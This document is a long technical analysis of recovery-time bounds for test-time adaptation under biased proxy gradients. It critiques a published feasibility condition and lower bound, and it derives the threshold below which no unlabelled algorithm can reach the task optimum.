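The start-up term vanishes with time. The noise term is proportional to η, so smaller steps reduce it. The bias term is the bias floor, which depends on neither t nor η. Each step adds ηζ of bias and removes a fraction of the excess risk proportional to η, so a smaller η reduces both by the same factor and leaves the floor unchanged.

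The table gives these terms for the running example, with G² = 1 and a batch variance σ²C_φ/B of 1.

| Step size η | Updates to halve the start-up term | Noise term | Bias term | Limit of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.100 | 0.02 | 0.120 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.010 | 0.02 | 0.030 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.021 |

The 0.02 is an artifact of the bound. With exact gradients, the updates in this example converge to the proxy optimum, where the excess risk is zero by definition. The recursion does not capture this convergence because it never uses the strong convexity of the proxy loss, which guarantees it. If excess risk is measured from the task optimum instead, the same derivation gives the same three terms, and the bias term is exact because the updates settle at a task loss 0.02 above the minimum.

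Ajalloeian and Stich tested their bound for biased gradient descent, which has the same form, on a quadratic loss with ten parameters. They added a constant of 0, 0.001 or 0.1 to the gradient, with and without random noise, at a fixed step size of 0.01. A small constant changed the level at which the loss settled only when there was no noise, because the noise term otherwise hid its effect. A plateau in the task loss is therefore not enough to tell whether bias or noise caused it. Reducing η would help to separate the two, since it shrinks only the noise term.

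In the version that Demidovich and colleagues prove, the bias term is twice as large, at ζ/(αμ) in the notation used here, or 0.04 in the running example. They let the gradient estimates grow with the loss and give up half of the shrinkage per step to control that growth. Zhou and colleagues keep the full shrinkage because they assume a fixed limit G.

Without the PL condition there may be no floor. Ajalloeian and Stich give the example of a loss equal to |x| outside the interval from −1 to 1 and rounded off inside it. Its slope is 1 everywhere above x = 1, however large the loss. If the available gradient is always 2 too low, it equals −1 there, so the algorithm increases x at every step, whatever the step size. Under the PL condition the true gradient would grow with the loss and eventually outweigh the error.

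### What correlated inputs cost

Successive inputs to a deployed model are often similar, like the frames of a video. A batch of 64 similar frames gives less information about the distribution than 64 independent images, so its average gradient is noisier. The factor C_φ accounts for this extra noise.

Zhou and colleagues measure dependence by the φ-mixing coefficient φ(i), the largest amount by which knowing everything up to some moment can change the probability of any event at least i steps later. It is zero for independent inputs. They assume that it decays geometrically, with φ(i) ≤ ϱⁱ for some 0 ≤ ϱ < 1.

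To get from probabilities to variances they use a known inequality, which Bradley (2005), in *Basic Properties of Strong Mixing Conditions. A Survey and Some Open Questions*, lists among the relations between such coefficients: the correlation between a quantity from the past and one from the future is at most 2√φ. Two single-input gradients that are i places apart therefore have a covariance of at most 2σ²ϱ^(i/2). The variance of an average of B gradients is 1/B² times the sum of their variances and twice the covariance of every pair. There are fewer than B pairs at each distance, so

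variance ≤ (σ²/B)(1 + 4(√ϱ + ϱ + ϱ√ϱ + …)) = σ²C_φ/B, where C_φ = 1 + 4√ϱ/(1 − √ϱ).

The ratio B/C_φ is the effective batch size, the number of independent inputs that would give the same bound. If ϱ = 0.25, then √ϱ = 0.5 and C_φ = 1 + 2/0.5 = 5, so a batch of 64 gives the same bound as about 13 independent inputs.

| ϱ | C_φ | Effective size of a batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 64 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 44 |
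| 0.25 | 5 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 10.7 | 6 |
| 0.81 | 37 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 75 | 0.9 |

The formula gives a worst case, and the last row cannot be exact because an average of 64 gradients is never noisier than the noisiest of them can be alone. For example, suppose the noise in each gradient is plus or minus a fixed amount, and its sign follows a two-state chain in which signs i places apart have correlation 0.25ⁱ. That chain has ϱ = 0.25, but its true variance inflation over a batch of 64 is 1.65, so the batch is worth about 39 independent inputs rather than the 13 the formula gives.

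C_φ covers correlation within a batch. To exclude correlation between batches, the proof assumes that each batch's gradient is correct on average given the past. This is false if neighbouring inputs are correlated, because the end of one batch helps to predict the start of the next. The effect depends on how long the correlation lasts. In the two-state chain, where the correlation between neighbours is 0.25, knowing the noise in the last input shifts the expected noise of the next batch of 64 by only 0.5% of that amount. If the correlation is 0.99, the shift is 73%. The next batch then largely repeats the error of the previous one, and the parameters have already moved in response to that error.

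Two recent papers analyse gradient descent without this assumption, for data from a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. They require the gradient to be correct only on average over the chain's long-run distribution. Their bounds depend on the mixing time, roughly the number of steps the chain needs to forget where it started. *High-Probability Bounds for SGD under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition with Markovian Noise* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) proves that the expected error after k steps is at most of order (mixing time)/k. Its high-probability bound contains the square of the mixing time, because the proof adds up all the future effects of the current state, which gives a quantity as large as the mixing time, and then applies an inequality that squares it.

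Sarkar, Chakrabartty and Aggarwal (2026), in *High-Probability PL-SGD with Markovian Noise*, reduce the error bound's dependence on the mixing time from quadratic to linear. They evaluate the noise at the parameters from some steps earlier. If the delay is longer than the mixing time, the current input is almost independent of those older parameters, and if the steps are small, the parameters have not moved far since then. They also show that no analysis can do better than linear. On the loss ½x², with noise from a two-state chain that rarely switches, the error after k steps is at least of order σ² × (mixing time)/k with constant probability, because the chain provides only about k/(mixing time) separate readings in those k steps.

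As ϱ approaches 1, C_φ grows like 8/(1 − ϱ), and the mixing time also grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ϱ). So the recovery time in Theorem 3.9 probably has the right dependence on correlation, even though its proof assumes that part of the correlation is absent. This is an inference from a related problem, because both papers on Markov chains assume that the long-run gradient is the true one, which excludes misleading proxies.

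### From an average to a probability

So far the bound limits only the expected excess risk. (ε, δ)-recovery also requires that the excess risk rarely exceeds ε. Markov's inequality uses the mean to bound the probability of exceeding ε. A nonnegative quantity with mean m exceeds a level s with probability at most m/s. If the mean is 1, for example, the quantity exceeds 10 at most a tenth of the time.

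The excess risk plus a is never negative, so

probability(excess > ε) ≤ (expected excess + a)/(ε + a).

The right side is at most δ if the numerator is at most εδ. Zhou and colleagues divide this budget as follows.

| Contribution to the numerator | Share of εδ | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias term in the expected excess | 1/4 | nothing in the algorithm |
| The a added to keep the excess nonnegative | 1/4 | nothing in the algorithm |
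| Batch noise | 1/8 | smaller steps or larger batches |
| Length of the proxy gradient | 1/8 | smaller steps |
| Start-up term | 1/4 | more updates |

The bias floor takes up the first two rows, so it can use at most a quarter of the budget, which means ζ/(2αμ) ≤ εδ/4. Multiplying by two gives the feasibility condition, ζ/(αμ) ≤ εδ/2. Once the start-up term has fallen to its share of the budget, it only gets smaller, and the other terms stay fixed, so the guarantee holds at every later step, as the definition requires.

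The proof establishes that the condition is sufficient; Zhou and colleagues also call it necessary for every algorithm, which is a separate claim.

In the running example, the condition is 0.02/0.5 ≤ εδ/2. At δ = 0.1, ε must be at least 0.8, which is forty times the bias floor of 0.02. An excess risk of 0.8 is very poor here, since it allows θ to lie anywhere between −1.08 and 1.48. A model that starts at θ = 1 has an excess risk of 0.30, so it meets the target before adapting. If the user tolerates only one failure in a hundred, the smallest admissible ε is 8.

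In general, ε must be at least 4/δ times the bias floor. The factor of 4 is mostly an artifact of the derivation. One factor of two comes from reserving half the error budget for the noise and start-up terms, which can be made arbitrarily small with smaller steps and a longer wait. The other comes from counting the bias twice. Applying Markov's inequality to the excess over the task optimum avoids this, because that excess is never negative, so it needs no correction, and it is always at least as large as the excess over the proxy optimum. With both changes, the same method would work for any ε above 1/δ times the floor, or 0.2 in the example.

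The remaining 1/δ comes from Markov's inequality. An average excess of 0.02 could come from an excess of 0.2 in one deployment out of ten and zero in the other nine. Ruling this out requires some information about how widely the loss varies around its mean, as well as the mean itself.

Kar and colleagues obtain such information by assuming a limit on the length of every noisy gradient. The limit may grow with the loss. For independent noise, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the error after k steps is at most of order log(k/δ)/k. Reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies 1/δ by 100 but only triples log(1/δ). Unlike (ε, δ)-recovery, the guarantee covers all steps of a run at once.

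The theorem of Kar and colleagues does not apply directly to test-time adaptation because it includes no alignment bias and its step sizes shrink over time, which would leave a model slow to respond to a later shift. But its proof separates the random part of the error from the rest and uses δ only to control the random part. The alignment bias adds at most ηζ at each update whichever batch arrives, so a proof of this kind would not include it in the random part or divide it by δ. Zhou and colleagues already assume a fixed limit on the length of stochastic gradients.

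### How long recovery takes

The budget also determines the step size. To keep the batch noise within its eighth, one can take

η = Bαμεδ/(2Lσ²C_φ).

The start-up term reaches its quarter after

τ = 1 + (1/(2ηαμ)) · log(4 × (starting excess)/(εδ))

updates. Substituting η gives a recovery time of order

(C_φ/(Bα²εδ)) · log((Δ_W + ε)/(εδ)),

with L, μ and σ omitted. The form in the theorem leaves out δ as well, treating it as a constant. That omission matters to anyone who wants high reliability, because a tenfold smaller δ makes the bound more than ten times as long.

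One factor of 1/α arises because a poorly aligned proxy pulls more weakly, which slows the shrinkage at a given step size. The other arises because the steps must then be smaller to keep noise from dominating that pull. The size of the shift enters only through the logarithm, because the start-up term shrinks geometrically. Zhou and colleagues measure that size by the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance the data must move to turn the old distribution into the new one.

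Suppose the running example starts at θ = 3, where the excess risk is 3.9, with ε = 0.8, δ = 0.1, G² = 9 and a batch variance of 9. Then η is 0.0022 and the bound is about 2,400 updates. Without noise, the excess risk falls below 0.8 after 318 updates at the same step size.

These formulas also require BG² ≤ σ²C_φ, which Zhou and colleagues call the canonical regime. This condition keeps the G² term no larger than the noise term, so the step size above controls both. It is more restrictive than its name suggests. Zhou and colleagues state G as a bound on every stochastic gradient, so the variance of a gradient cannot exceed G². If σ² is the actual variance, the condition then holds only when the effective batch size is at most 1. The proof uses G only to bound the expected gradients, which makes the condition less restrictive. With B = 64 and C_φ = 5, it still requires the noise in a single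 gradient, σ, to be at least 3.6 times G.

Outside the regime, Zhou and colleagues absorb the G² term into the constant in the order notation, which hides a difference in recovery time. The step size must be at most αμεδ/(2LG²) there, so the recovery time in this proof is proportional to G²/(α²εδ), and larger batches no longer shorten it.

### The synthetic test

Zhou and colleagues tested the predicted recovery times on a problem with one parameter. The task loss is ½(θ − θ*)², and the shift moves the task optimum θ* from 0 to 3. The proxy gradient is α times the task gradient plus a small fixed bias and Gaussian noise of variance 9/B, where B is the batch size. The target is ε = 1. They set B = 16 and averaged the recovery times over 100 runs.

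| α | Lower bound for any algorithm | Measured τ | Predicted order | τα² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59.0 | 322 | 311.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.10 | 15.6 | 77 | 78.0 | 0.77 |
| 0.20 | 4.1 | 19 | 19.5 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.7 | 4 | 3.1 | 1.00 |

A tenfold increase in α cut the recovery time τ from 322 steps to 4, and τα² stayed nearly constant, as the theorem predicts. At α = 0.2, raising the batch size B from 1 to 64 cut τ from 323.5 steps to 6, with τB between 304 and 384. These products deviate most when recovery takes only 4 or 6 steps, where a single step makes a large difference.

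The column of predicted orders omits δ and the numerical constants, which is why some measured times exceed the predictions. When these are included, with δ = 0.1, the proof guarantees recovery at α = 0.05 only after about 11,700 steps, roughly 36 times the measured time.

The agreement is also less informative than it looks, because the start-up term alone would produce it. Recovery here means reducing the distance to the optimum from 3 to √2, which takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηα). The theorem sets η proportional to αB, so the number of steps is proportional to 1/(α²B) regardless of the noise. With no noise or bias and a step size equal to α, recovery takes 75 steps at α = 0.1 and 19 at α = 0.2, compared with the measured 77 and 19.

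The experiment did not test the feasibility condition. Zhou and colleagues fixed ζ at 0.001 throughout. At δ = 0.1, the value that reproduces their lower bounds, the condition requires ζ/α to be at most 0.05, and the largest ratio tested was 0.02. Every run therefore satisfied the condition, with a bias floor of at most 0.01 against a target of 1. The noise was also independent from step to step, so C_φ was 1 and the experiment did not test the predicted harm from correlated noise either. A test of the condition would have to raise ζ until ζ/α exceeds the limit and record whether recovery fails.

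## Whether that limit on bias is necessary

Theorem 3.9 guarantees recovery for the fixed-step loop if ζ/(αμ) is at most εδ/2. In Remark 3.10, Zhou and colleagues claim that when the bias exceeds this limit, no algorithm can guarantee (ε, δ)-recovery, however long it runs. This is false, because gradient descent on the proxy loss, kept inside the region where the assumptions hold, achieves (ε, δ)-recovery whatever the bias. Theorem 3.3, their lower bound on the recovery time of every algorithm, does not support the claim either, since the bound is finite for every ζ and falls as ζ grows.

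### Two worlds that an algorithm must tell apart

A lower bound that applies to every algorithm has to specify what an algorithm can observe. *Information-theoretic lower bounds on the oracle complexity of stochastic convex optimization* (Agarwal, Bartlett and colleagues, 2010) uses a model that Nemirovski and Yudin introduced. The algorithm chooses parameters, and an oracle returns a noisy loss value and gradient that are correct on average. The model measures efficiency by the number of queries. Zhou and colleagues' oracle returns only the average proxy gradient on a batch, with no labels or task losses. In their setting, the gradients come from the proxy loss but the task loss determines whether the algorithm has succeeded, whereas Agarwal and colleagues use the same loss for both.

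The proof uses Le Cam's two-point method, which requires two possible worlds where no single answer is good in both and the data look nearly alike (Han, 2021, *Le Cam's two-point method*). If an algorithm did well in both worlds, its answer would reveal which one it was in, and the data do not contain enough information for that.

Zhou and colleagues build their two worlds with a single parameter. The task loss is ½(θ − m)², and after the shift m is either 0 or Δ. The proxy gradient is α(θ − m) + ξ, where ξ is a small constant bias, and the model starts halfway between the two proxy optima.

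The first requirement determines Δ. In either world, an excess risk of at most ε keeps θ within √(ζ/α + 2ε) + √(ζ/α) of the proxy optimum. The proof sets Δ to twice this distance, so that no θ succeeds in both worlds. (With no bias, Δ has to be very slightly larger, because the midpoint would otherwise have an excess risk of exactly ε in both.)

The second requirement concerns the gradients. Wherever the algorithm puts θ, the expected proxy gradients in the two worlds differ by αΔ, so no clever choice of θ makes the worlds easier to distinguish. Zhou and colleagues model each batch gradient as a normal variable with variance σ²C_φ/B. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how strongly, on average, the data favour the true world over the other one. For two normal distributions with equal variance, it is the squared difference of the means divided by twice the variance. It adds up over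 independent batches, so after τ batches it equals

τB(αΔ)²/(2σ²C_φ).

It remains to convert this into a probability of failure. The total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two worlds give to any event. It is 0 if the data are identical in distribution and 1 if one can always tell the worlds apart. In at least one of the worlds, the algorithm fails with probability at least ½(1 − TV). To keep this at or below δ, TV must be at least 1 − 2δ. Pinsker's inequality states that TV is at most √(KL/2), so the divergence must reach 2(1 − 2δ)². Solving for τ gives

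τ ≥ (σ²C_φ/B) · (1 − 2δ)² / (α(√(ζ + 2αε) + √ζ)²).

For example, if α = 0.5, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.1, the bias is zero and the batch variance is 1, then Δ is 0.894 and the expected gradients differ by 0.447. Each batch adds 0.1 to the divergence, which must reach 1.28, so every algorithm needs at least 13 batches.

### What the lower bound establishes

Without bias, the last factor in the bound is 1/(2α²ε). Halving α halves the difference between the expected gradients, and detecting a difference half as large in the same noise takes four times as many batches. Doubling the batch size halves the noise variance, which halves the number of batches needed. The upper bound in Theorem 3.9 depends on α, B and ε in the same way, apart from a logarithm. The simple loop is therefore close to the best possible on problems like these two worlds when the bias is small compared with αε.

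The two bounds depend differently on δ. As δ falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the factor (1 − 2δ)² rises only from 0.64 to 0.996, while the upper bound grows more than a hundredfold. The factor C_φ is also less well supported than the others, because Zhou and colleagues insert the largest variance that their formula for correlated inputs allows without constructing a stream that attains it. No stream can attain it when the correlation is very strong.

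Using only one parameter is less of a restriction than it may seem, because the region in Zhou and colleagues' assumptions is a Euclidean ball. For convex functions with bounded slopes, Agarwal and colleagues prove that the error after T queries on a Euclidean ball is at least of order 1/√T, regardless of dimension. On a d-dimensional cube, their lower bound is of order √(d/T).

### A bound that falls as the bias grows

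If the feasibility condition were necessary, the minimum recovery time would become infinite at its boundary. With α = 0.5, μ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the boundary is at ζ = 0.0025. The table gives the separation Δ and the factor 1/(α(√(ζ + 2αε) + √ζ)²) at that point and on either side of it.

| ζ | Separation Δ | Factor in the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 20 |
| 0.0025 | 1.05 | 14.6 |
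| 0.02 | 1.38 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 4.19 | 0.9 |

The factor declines smoothly through the limit of ζ = 0.0025. At ζ = 0.5, 200 times the limit, the bound is less than a twentieth of its value without bias. The two worlds in the proof move further apart as ζ grows, which makes them easier to distinguish. With a batch variance of 1, their expected gradients at ζ = 0.5 differ by 2.1 standard deviations, so ten batches are enough to identify the right world with an error rate below one in a thousand.

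Zhou and colleagues interpret the formula differently. In Remark 3.4, they note that the term containing ζ does not vanish as ε goes to zero, and they take this as a sign of an error floor. But the term is in the denominator, so it limits the lower bound, not the accuracy an algorithm can reach. With no bias, the bound grows without limit as ε shrinks, as expected for a stricter target. With ζ = 0.02, the factor never exceeds 25, however small ε becomes.

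The decline cannot reflect the true difficulty of the problem either. A proxy that satisfies the alignment inequality with ζ = 0 also satisfies it with every larger ζ, so raising ζ only adds problems to the class that an algorithm must handle, and the worst case cannot get easier. Using the two unbiased worlds at every ζ repairs the bound and keeps the factor at 20. The published construction is itself almost unbiased. At ζ = 0.02, its proxy and task optima are 0.014 apart, although the alignment inequality allows 0.2.

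Two-point arguments can establish an error floor that more data cannot lower, but only if the two worlds produce data with the same distribution. In an example from Han's lecture, one estimates the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 after someone has corrupted a fixed fraction of the data. If that fraction is 10%, the corruption can make the data's distribution the same whether the mean is 0 or 0.28. The worst-case mean squared error is then at least about 0.02, however large the sample.

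Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, apply the same principle to the choice between adapting a model and leaving it alone. They describe two worlds in which three kinds of input occur with the same frequencies. Adaptation lowers the error rate from 56% to 25% in one world and raises it from 21% to 53% in the other. Unlabelled inputs cannot distinguish the two worlds, so any rule for choosing is wrong at least half the time on average, even with unlimited data. If the evidence differs between the worlds, their bound on the average probability of a wrong choice is (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of evidence. In Theorem 3.3, every batch provides some evidence, so TV approaches 1 and the bound goes to zero as batches accumulate.

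### The proxy optimum is always reachable

Remark 3.10 is false when excess risk is measured from the proxy optimum, as Zhou and colleagues define it. The weakness of Theorem 3.3 is not enough to show this, because the remark could still be true for another reason. The following proof is not in their paper, but it uses only their assumptions and a standard result on gradient descent.

The algorithm is projected gradient descent on the proxy loss. It takes a step against the batch gradient, and if the step would leave the region around the starting model, it moves the parameters to the nearest point inside. The step size is 1/(μt) at the t-th update after the shift. The algorithm uses no labels, so Remark 3.10 covers it.

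Let θ* be the proxy optimum and dₜ the average squared distance from θₜ to θ*. The region is a ball that contains θ*, so projection never increases this distance. Expanding the square for one update gives

dₜ₊₁ ≤ dₜ − 2η × (average of ⟨∇ψ(θₜ), θₜ − θ*⟩) + η²G².

The true proxy gradient ∇ψ can replace the batch gradient in the middle term because Zhou and colleagues assume that the batch gradient is correct on average given the past. The last term uses their limit G on the length of stochastic gradients. Since the proxy loss is μ-strongly convex, the inner product is at least μ‖θₜ − θ*‖², and therefore

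dₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 2ημ)dₜ + η²G².

With η = 1/(μt), induction on t gives dₜ ≤ 4G²/(μ²t), which is a lemma in *Making Gradient Descent Optimal for Strongly Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Rakhlin, Shamir and Sridharan, 2011). The bound concerns only the proxy loss, so neither α nor ζ appears in it.

The last step returns to the task loss. Zhou and colleagues assume that the task gradient also has length at most G in the region, so the excess risk over the proxy optimum is at most G times the distance to θ*. After t updates, that distance averages at most 2G/(μ√t). By Markov's inequality, the probability of an excess risk above ε is at most 2G²/(με√t), which is δ or less once

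t ≥ 4G⁴/(μ²ε²δ²).

The bound on the failure probability keeps shrinking afterwards, so the guarantee holds at every later step, as the definition of recovery requires. Recovery therefore takes at most order G⁴/(μ²ε²δ²) updates for any ζ. Applying Markov's inequality to the squared distance instead improves 1/δ² to 1/δ.

For very small δ, the time can be even shorter. Rakhlin and colleagues prove a version of the lemma that replaces 1/δ with log(log(T)/δ) and holds with probability 1 − δ for all steps up to T at once. Its constant is 624, so in a run of a million steps it gives a shorter time than the 1/δ version only if δ is below about 0.0006.

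### The running example beyond the limit

In the running example, suppose the proxy loss on an input x is ½(θ − x)² and the inputs have mean zero. Gradient descent with step sizes 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and no projection, keeps θ equal to the average of all inputs since the shift. θ therefore approaches the proxy optimum at zero, as a sample average approaches the true mean, wherever the task optimum is.

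The table shows how many updates recovery takes at δ = 0.1, assuming the batch averages are normal with variance 1. In the last row, the task optimum is 1 instead of 0.2, which raises ζ to 0.5 at α = 0.5.

| Task optimum | ζ | Target ε | ζ/(αμ) as a multiple of εδ/2 | Updates to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 80 | 813 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 800 | about 67,000 |
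| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 200 | 181 |

The algorithm recovers in all four cases, even though each violates the feasibility condition. The general bound is far looser than these figures. For a model that starts at θ = 1 in a region extending 1.5 to either side, G² is 7.25, and the 1/δ version of the bound gives about 210,000 updates for the first row.

Shrinking steps simplify the proof but require knowing when the shift happened. A small fixed step avoids this, and the average squared distance then settles at no more than ηG²/(2μ). Reducing η makes this bound as small as necessary, though recovery then takes longer by a logarithmic factor. So the feasibility condition is not necessary even for the loop in Theorem 3.9, as long as the parameters stay in the region. The proof of that theorem needs the condition only because it doesn't use the strong convexity of the proxy loss.

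Bias does slow recovery. At the proxy optimum of the running example, the task loss has a slope of −0.2, so any drift to the left raises it. To keep the excess risk at or below 0.01, θ can go no lower than −0.045, compared with −0.141 without bias. When ε is small, the allowed drift is proportional to ε instead of √ε, so the number of updates grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

Le Cam's method shows that no algorithm can avoid needing more batches as the bias grows. The argument pairs the running example with a mirror image whose proxy optimum lies just over 0.09 to the left, and whose task optimum lies another 0.2 beyond that. No θ has an excess risk of at most 0.01 in both cases, and the calculation above gives a minimum of 317 batches, compared with the 813 that averaging takes. Unlike the bound in Theorem 3.3, this minimum rises with the bias, but it is still finite.

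The argument also narrows what Theorem 3.3 establishes about α. The recovery time of projected descent depends on μ but not on α. In Zhou and colleagues' two worlds, the slope of the proxy gradient is α, so μ shrinks with α. This choice affects how the lower bound depends on α, although they write that it does not. If μ and G stay fixed while α shrinks, projected descent takes no longer than before, so the minimum time cannot keep growing as 1/α². That growth applies to a proxy loss that is shallow compared with the noise in its gradients.

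### If the target is the task optimum

Remark 3.10 can be read more charitably. Zhou and colleagues explain there that a proxy with too much bias fails to give "reliable guidance toward the true objective". The true objective is the task loss, so they may have had the task optimum in mind as the target. Reaching the proxy optimum is not always enough to meet that target. In the running example, projected descent settles at a task loss 0.02 above the minimum, so if the loss must be within ε = 0.01 of the minimum, it eventually fails at almost every step. Some limit on the bias is unavoidable for this target, because different tasks can produce the same proxy gradients. But their definition of recovery and both of their theorems use the proxy optimum.

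εδ/2 is the wrong limit on the bias even when the target is the task optimum. Projected descent can get arbitrarily close to the proxy optimum with any desired probability, so it can reach any ε above the bias floor, for any δ. In the running example with δ = 0.1, it can reach ε = 0.03 after 813 updates, while the feasibility condition would require ε to be at least 0.8.

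## Why no algorithm can reach the task optimum when the bias dominates

Excess risk now means the task loss minus its minimum, so it is measured from the task optimum instead of the proxy optimum. In the running example, no algorithm without labels can guarantee an excess risk below 0.02, the bias floor. More unlabelled data does not help, because two tasks with different optima can produce exactly the same inputs.

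### Two tasks behind the same inputs

Suppose each input is a number x, each label y is +1 or −1, and the model gives every input the same score θ. The proxy loss on an input is ½(θ − x)² and the task loss is ½(θ − y)². Before the shift, the inputs average 1 and every label is +1, so the model starts at θ = 1. After the shift, the inputs average 0 and the labels don't depend on them. The mean label is then 0.2 in one possible world, the plus world, where 60% of the labels are +1, and −0.2 in another, the minus world, where 40% are +1.

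Apart from constants, the expected proxy loss is ½θ² in both worlds. The expected task loss is ½(θ − 0.2)² in the plus world, which is the running example, and ½(θ + 0.2)² in the minus world, its mirror image. Both satisfy alignment with α = 0.5 and ζ = 0.02. In the minus world the task gradient is θ + 0.2, and subtracting the right side of the alignment inequality from the left gives

θ(θ + 0.2) − 0.5(θ + 0.2)² + 0.02 = ½θ²,

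the same nonnegative remainder as in the plus world. All the losses have curvature 1, so L = μ = 1.

| θ | Excess risk, plus world | Excess risk, minus world |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.080 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| −0.1 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| −0.2 | 0.080 | 0 |

The larger of the two excess risks is ½(|θ| + 0.2)², which is at least 0.02. Therefore, θ must be positive to meet a target ε below 0.02 in the plus world, and negative to meet it in the minus world.

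An algorithm receives the training data and the new inputs, which have the same distribution in both worlds. Anything it computes from them, including proxy gradients and random choices, therefore has the same distribution too. Let p be the probability that θ is positive at a given step. The algorithm fails with probability at least 1 − p in the plus world and at least p in the minus world, so in one of them it fails with probability at least one half. Recovery in both worlds would require both failure probabilities to be at most δ from some step onwards, which is impossible for any δ below one half.

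This argument holds for any number of steps and any batch size, even if the algorithm knows the exact distribution of the inputs and knows that these two worlds are the only possibilities. In the two worlds behind Theorem 3.3, by contrast, the proxy gradients have different averages, so an algorithm can tell the worlds apart with enough batches.

Stopping early, after 15 exact updates, works almost perfectly in the plus world, but in the minus world it leaves an excess risk of 0.082, about four times the excess risk at the proxy optimum. A different proxy loss would not help, because any loss computed from the inputs alone takes the same values in both worlds. Its optimum therefore has an excess risk of at least 0.02 in one of them.

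An algorithm can achieve a failure probability of exactly one half by tossing a coin between θ = 0.2 and θ = −0.2. But a wrong guess has an excess risk of 0.08, so the average excess risk is 0.04, twice that of the proxy optimum. The average of the two worlds' excess risks at any θ is 0.02 + ½θ², which is the proxy loss plus a constant. Minimising the proxy therefore gives the lowest expected excess risk when the two worlds are equally likely, and it also gives the lowest worst-case excess risk.

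Guessing the task optimum gets harder with more parameters. Suppose it can lie in any direction from the proxy optimum, at a distance of 0.2. The alignment inequality still holds with the same constants. For ε = 0.01, even a guess at the best possible distance from the proxy optimum succeeds only if its direction is within 45 degrees of the right one. So for every algorithm there is a task on which it fails with probability at least 75% with two parameters, 85% with three and 99% with ten.

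### The threshold for other constants

To extend the argument beyond α = 0.5, ζ = 0.02 and μ = 1, let the proxy loss be αμθ² and let the two task losses be

(μ/2)(θ − c)² and (μ/2)(θ + c)², with c = √(ζ/α)/μ.

The left side of the alignment inequality now exceeds the right by αμ²θ² on both tasks, so both satisfy it. At θ = 0, the excess risk is (μ/2)c² = ζ/(2αμ) on both tasks, and every other θ gives a higher excess risk on one of them. The rest of the argument is unchanged, so for any ε below ζ/(2αμ) and any δ below one half, no algorithm achieves (ε, δ)-recovery relative to the task optimum on both tasks.

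The construction must also satisfy the other assumptions of Zhou and colleagues. The region around the starting model must extend at least c on either side of the proxy optimum, so that it contains both task optima, and the limits on gradient length and variance must be large enough to allow these losses. Zhou and colleagues use the same μ and L for the task and proxy losses, so the proxy's curvature must lie between μ and L. Here that curvature is 2αμ, so α must lie between ½ and L/(2μ).

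For α below ½, a pair of quadratic worlds can still be built with a proxy of curvature μ, but the unavoidable excess risk is 4α(1 − α) times the bias floor, which is 75% of the floor at α = 0.25 and 36% at α = 0.1. The restriction on α exists only because the two losses share their constants. If the proxy has its own curvature limits, the construction works for every positive α. The bias floor stays the same because its derivation doesn't use the proxy's curvature.

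### Why the threshold is sharp

Any target above the floor is attainable, because projected gradient descent on the proxy gets as close to the proxy optimum as the user likes. To meet a target ε, it has to bring the task loss to within ε − ζ/(2αμ) of its value at the proxy optimum. The bound from the previous section gives the time this takes:

t ≥ 4G⁴ / (μ²δ²(ε − ζ/(2αμ))²).

The required time grows without limit as ε approaches the floor. The table shows how many updates the previous section's averaging algorithm needs for the running example at δ = 0.1, again with a batch variance of 1.

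| Target ε above the task minimum | Updates needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | no number is enough |
| 0.021 | about 67,000 |
| 0.03 | 813 |
| 0.12 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 2 |

The last row is the smallest target that the published feasibility condition permits at this bias and this δ. With α = 0.5 and μ = 1, a target of ε = 0.1 is attainable for any bias ζ below 0.1, but the published condition at δ = 0.1 allows ζ only up to 0.0025. That is stricter by a factor of 4/δ, which is 40 here and 4,000 at δ = 0.001. The true threshold does not depend on δ because the distance between the two optima is the same in every run. Only the noise varies between runs, and waiting longer reduces it.

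Zhou and colleagues do not state this threshold, but it follows from their assumptions. Their Lemma D.1 gives the upper half, and the two worlds give the lower half. They do note that more recovery time alone cannot remove the bias of an imperfect proxy, which is correct when the target is the task optimum.

The same pair of worlds limits what anyone can prove about biased gradient descent. Demidovich and colleagues prove a bound whose bias term is twice the threshold, so a better analysis or algorithm could reduce that term by at most a factor of two.

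### Learning a classifier for new data

Arguments of this kind are older than test-time adaptation. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied a learner that has labelled examples from a source distribution and unlabelled inputs from a target distribution, and must produce a classifier for the target. They considered three assumptions:

- The source and target inputs have similar distributions, as far as the available classifiers can tell.
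- Some available classifier has a low error on both source and target.
- The probability of each label given the input is the same in both, a condition known as covariate shift.

Learning is possible when the source and target inputs are similar and a single classifier does well on both. If either assumption is missing, assuming covariate shift instead is not enough. For every learner and every sample size, some labelling of the target then gives the learner an error of at least one half, with probability at least one half.

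When no good joint classifier exists, the construction places the source inputs at odd multiples of a small spacing along a line, all labelled 0, and the target inputs at even multiples. Shrinking the spacing makes the two sets of inputs arbitrarily similar, but they never share a point. The source labels are therefore consistent both with a rule that labels every target input 0 and with one that labels every target input 1. Any classifier's target error rates under these two rules add up to 1.

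An error of one half is no better than a coin toss, whereas the loss in the plus and minus worlds is only 0.02. The difference is due to the alignment condition, which limits how far apart two task optima can be when the proxy is the same, and therefore how much harm comes from not knowing which task is the real one.

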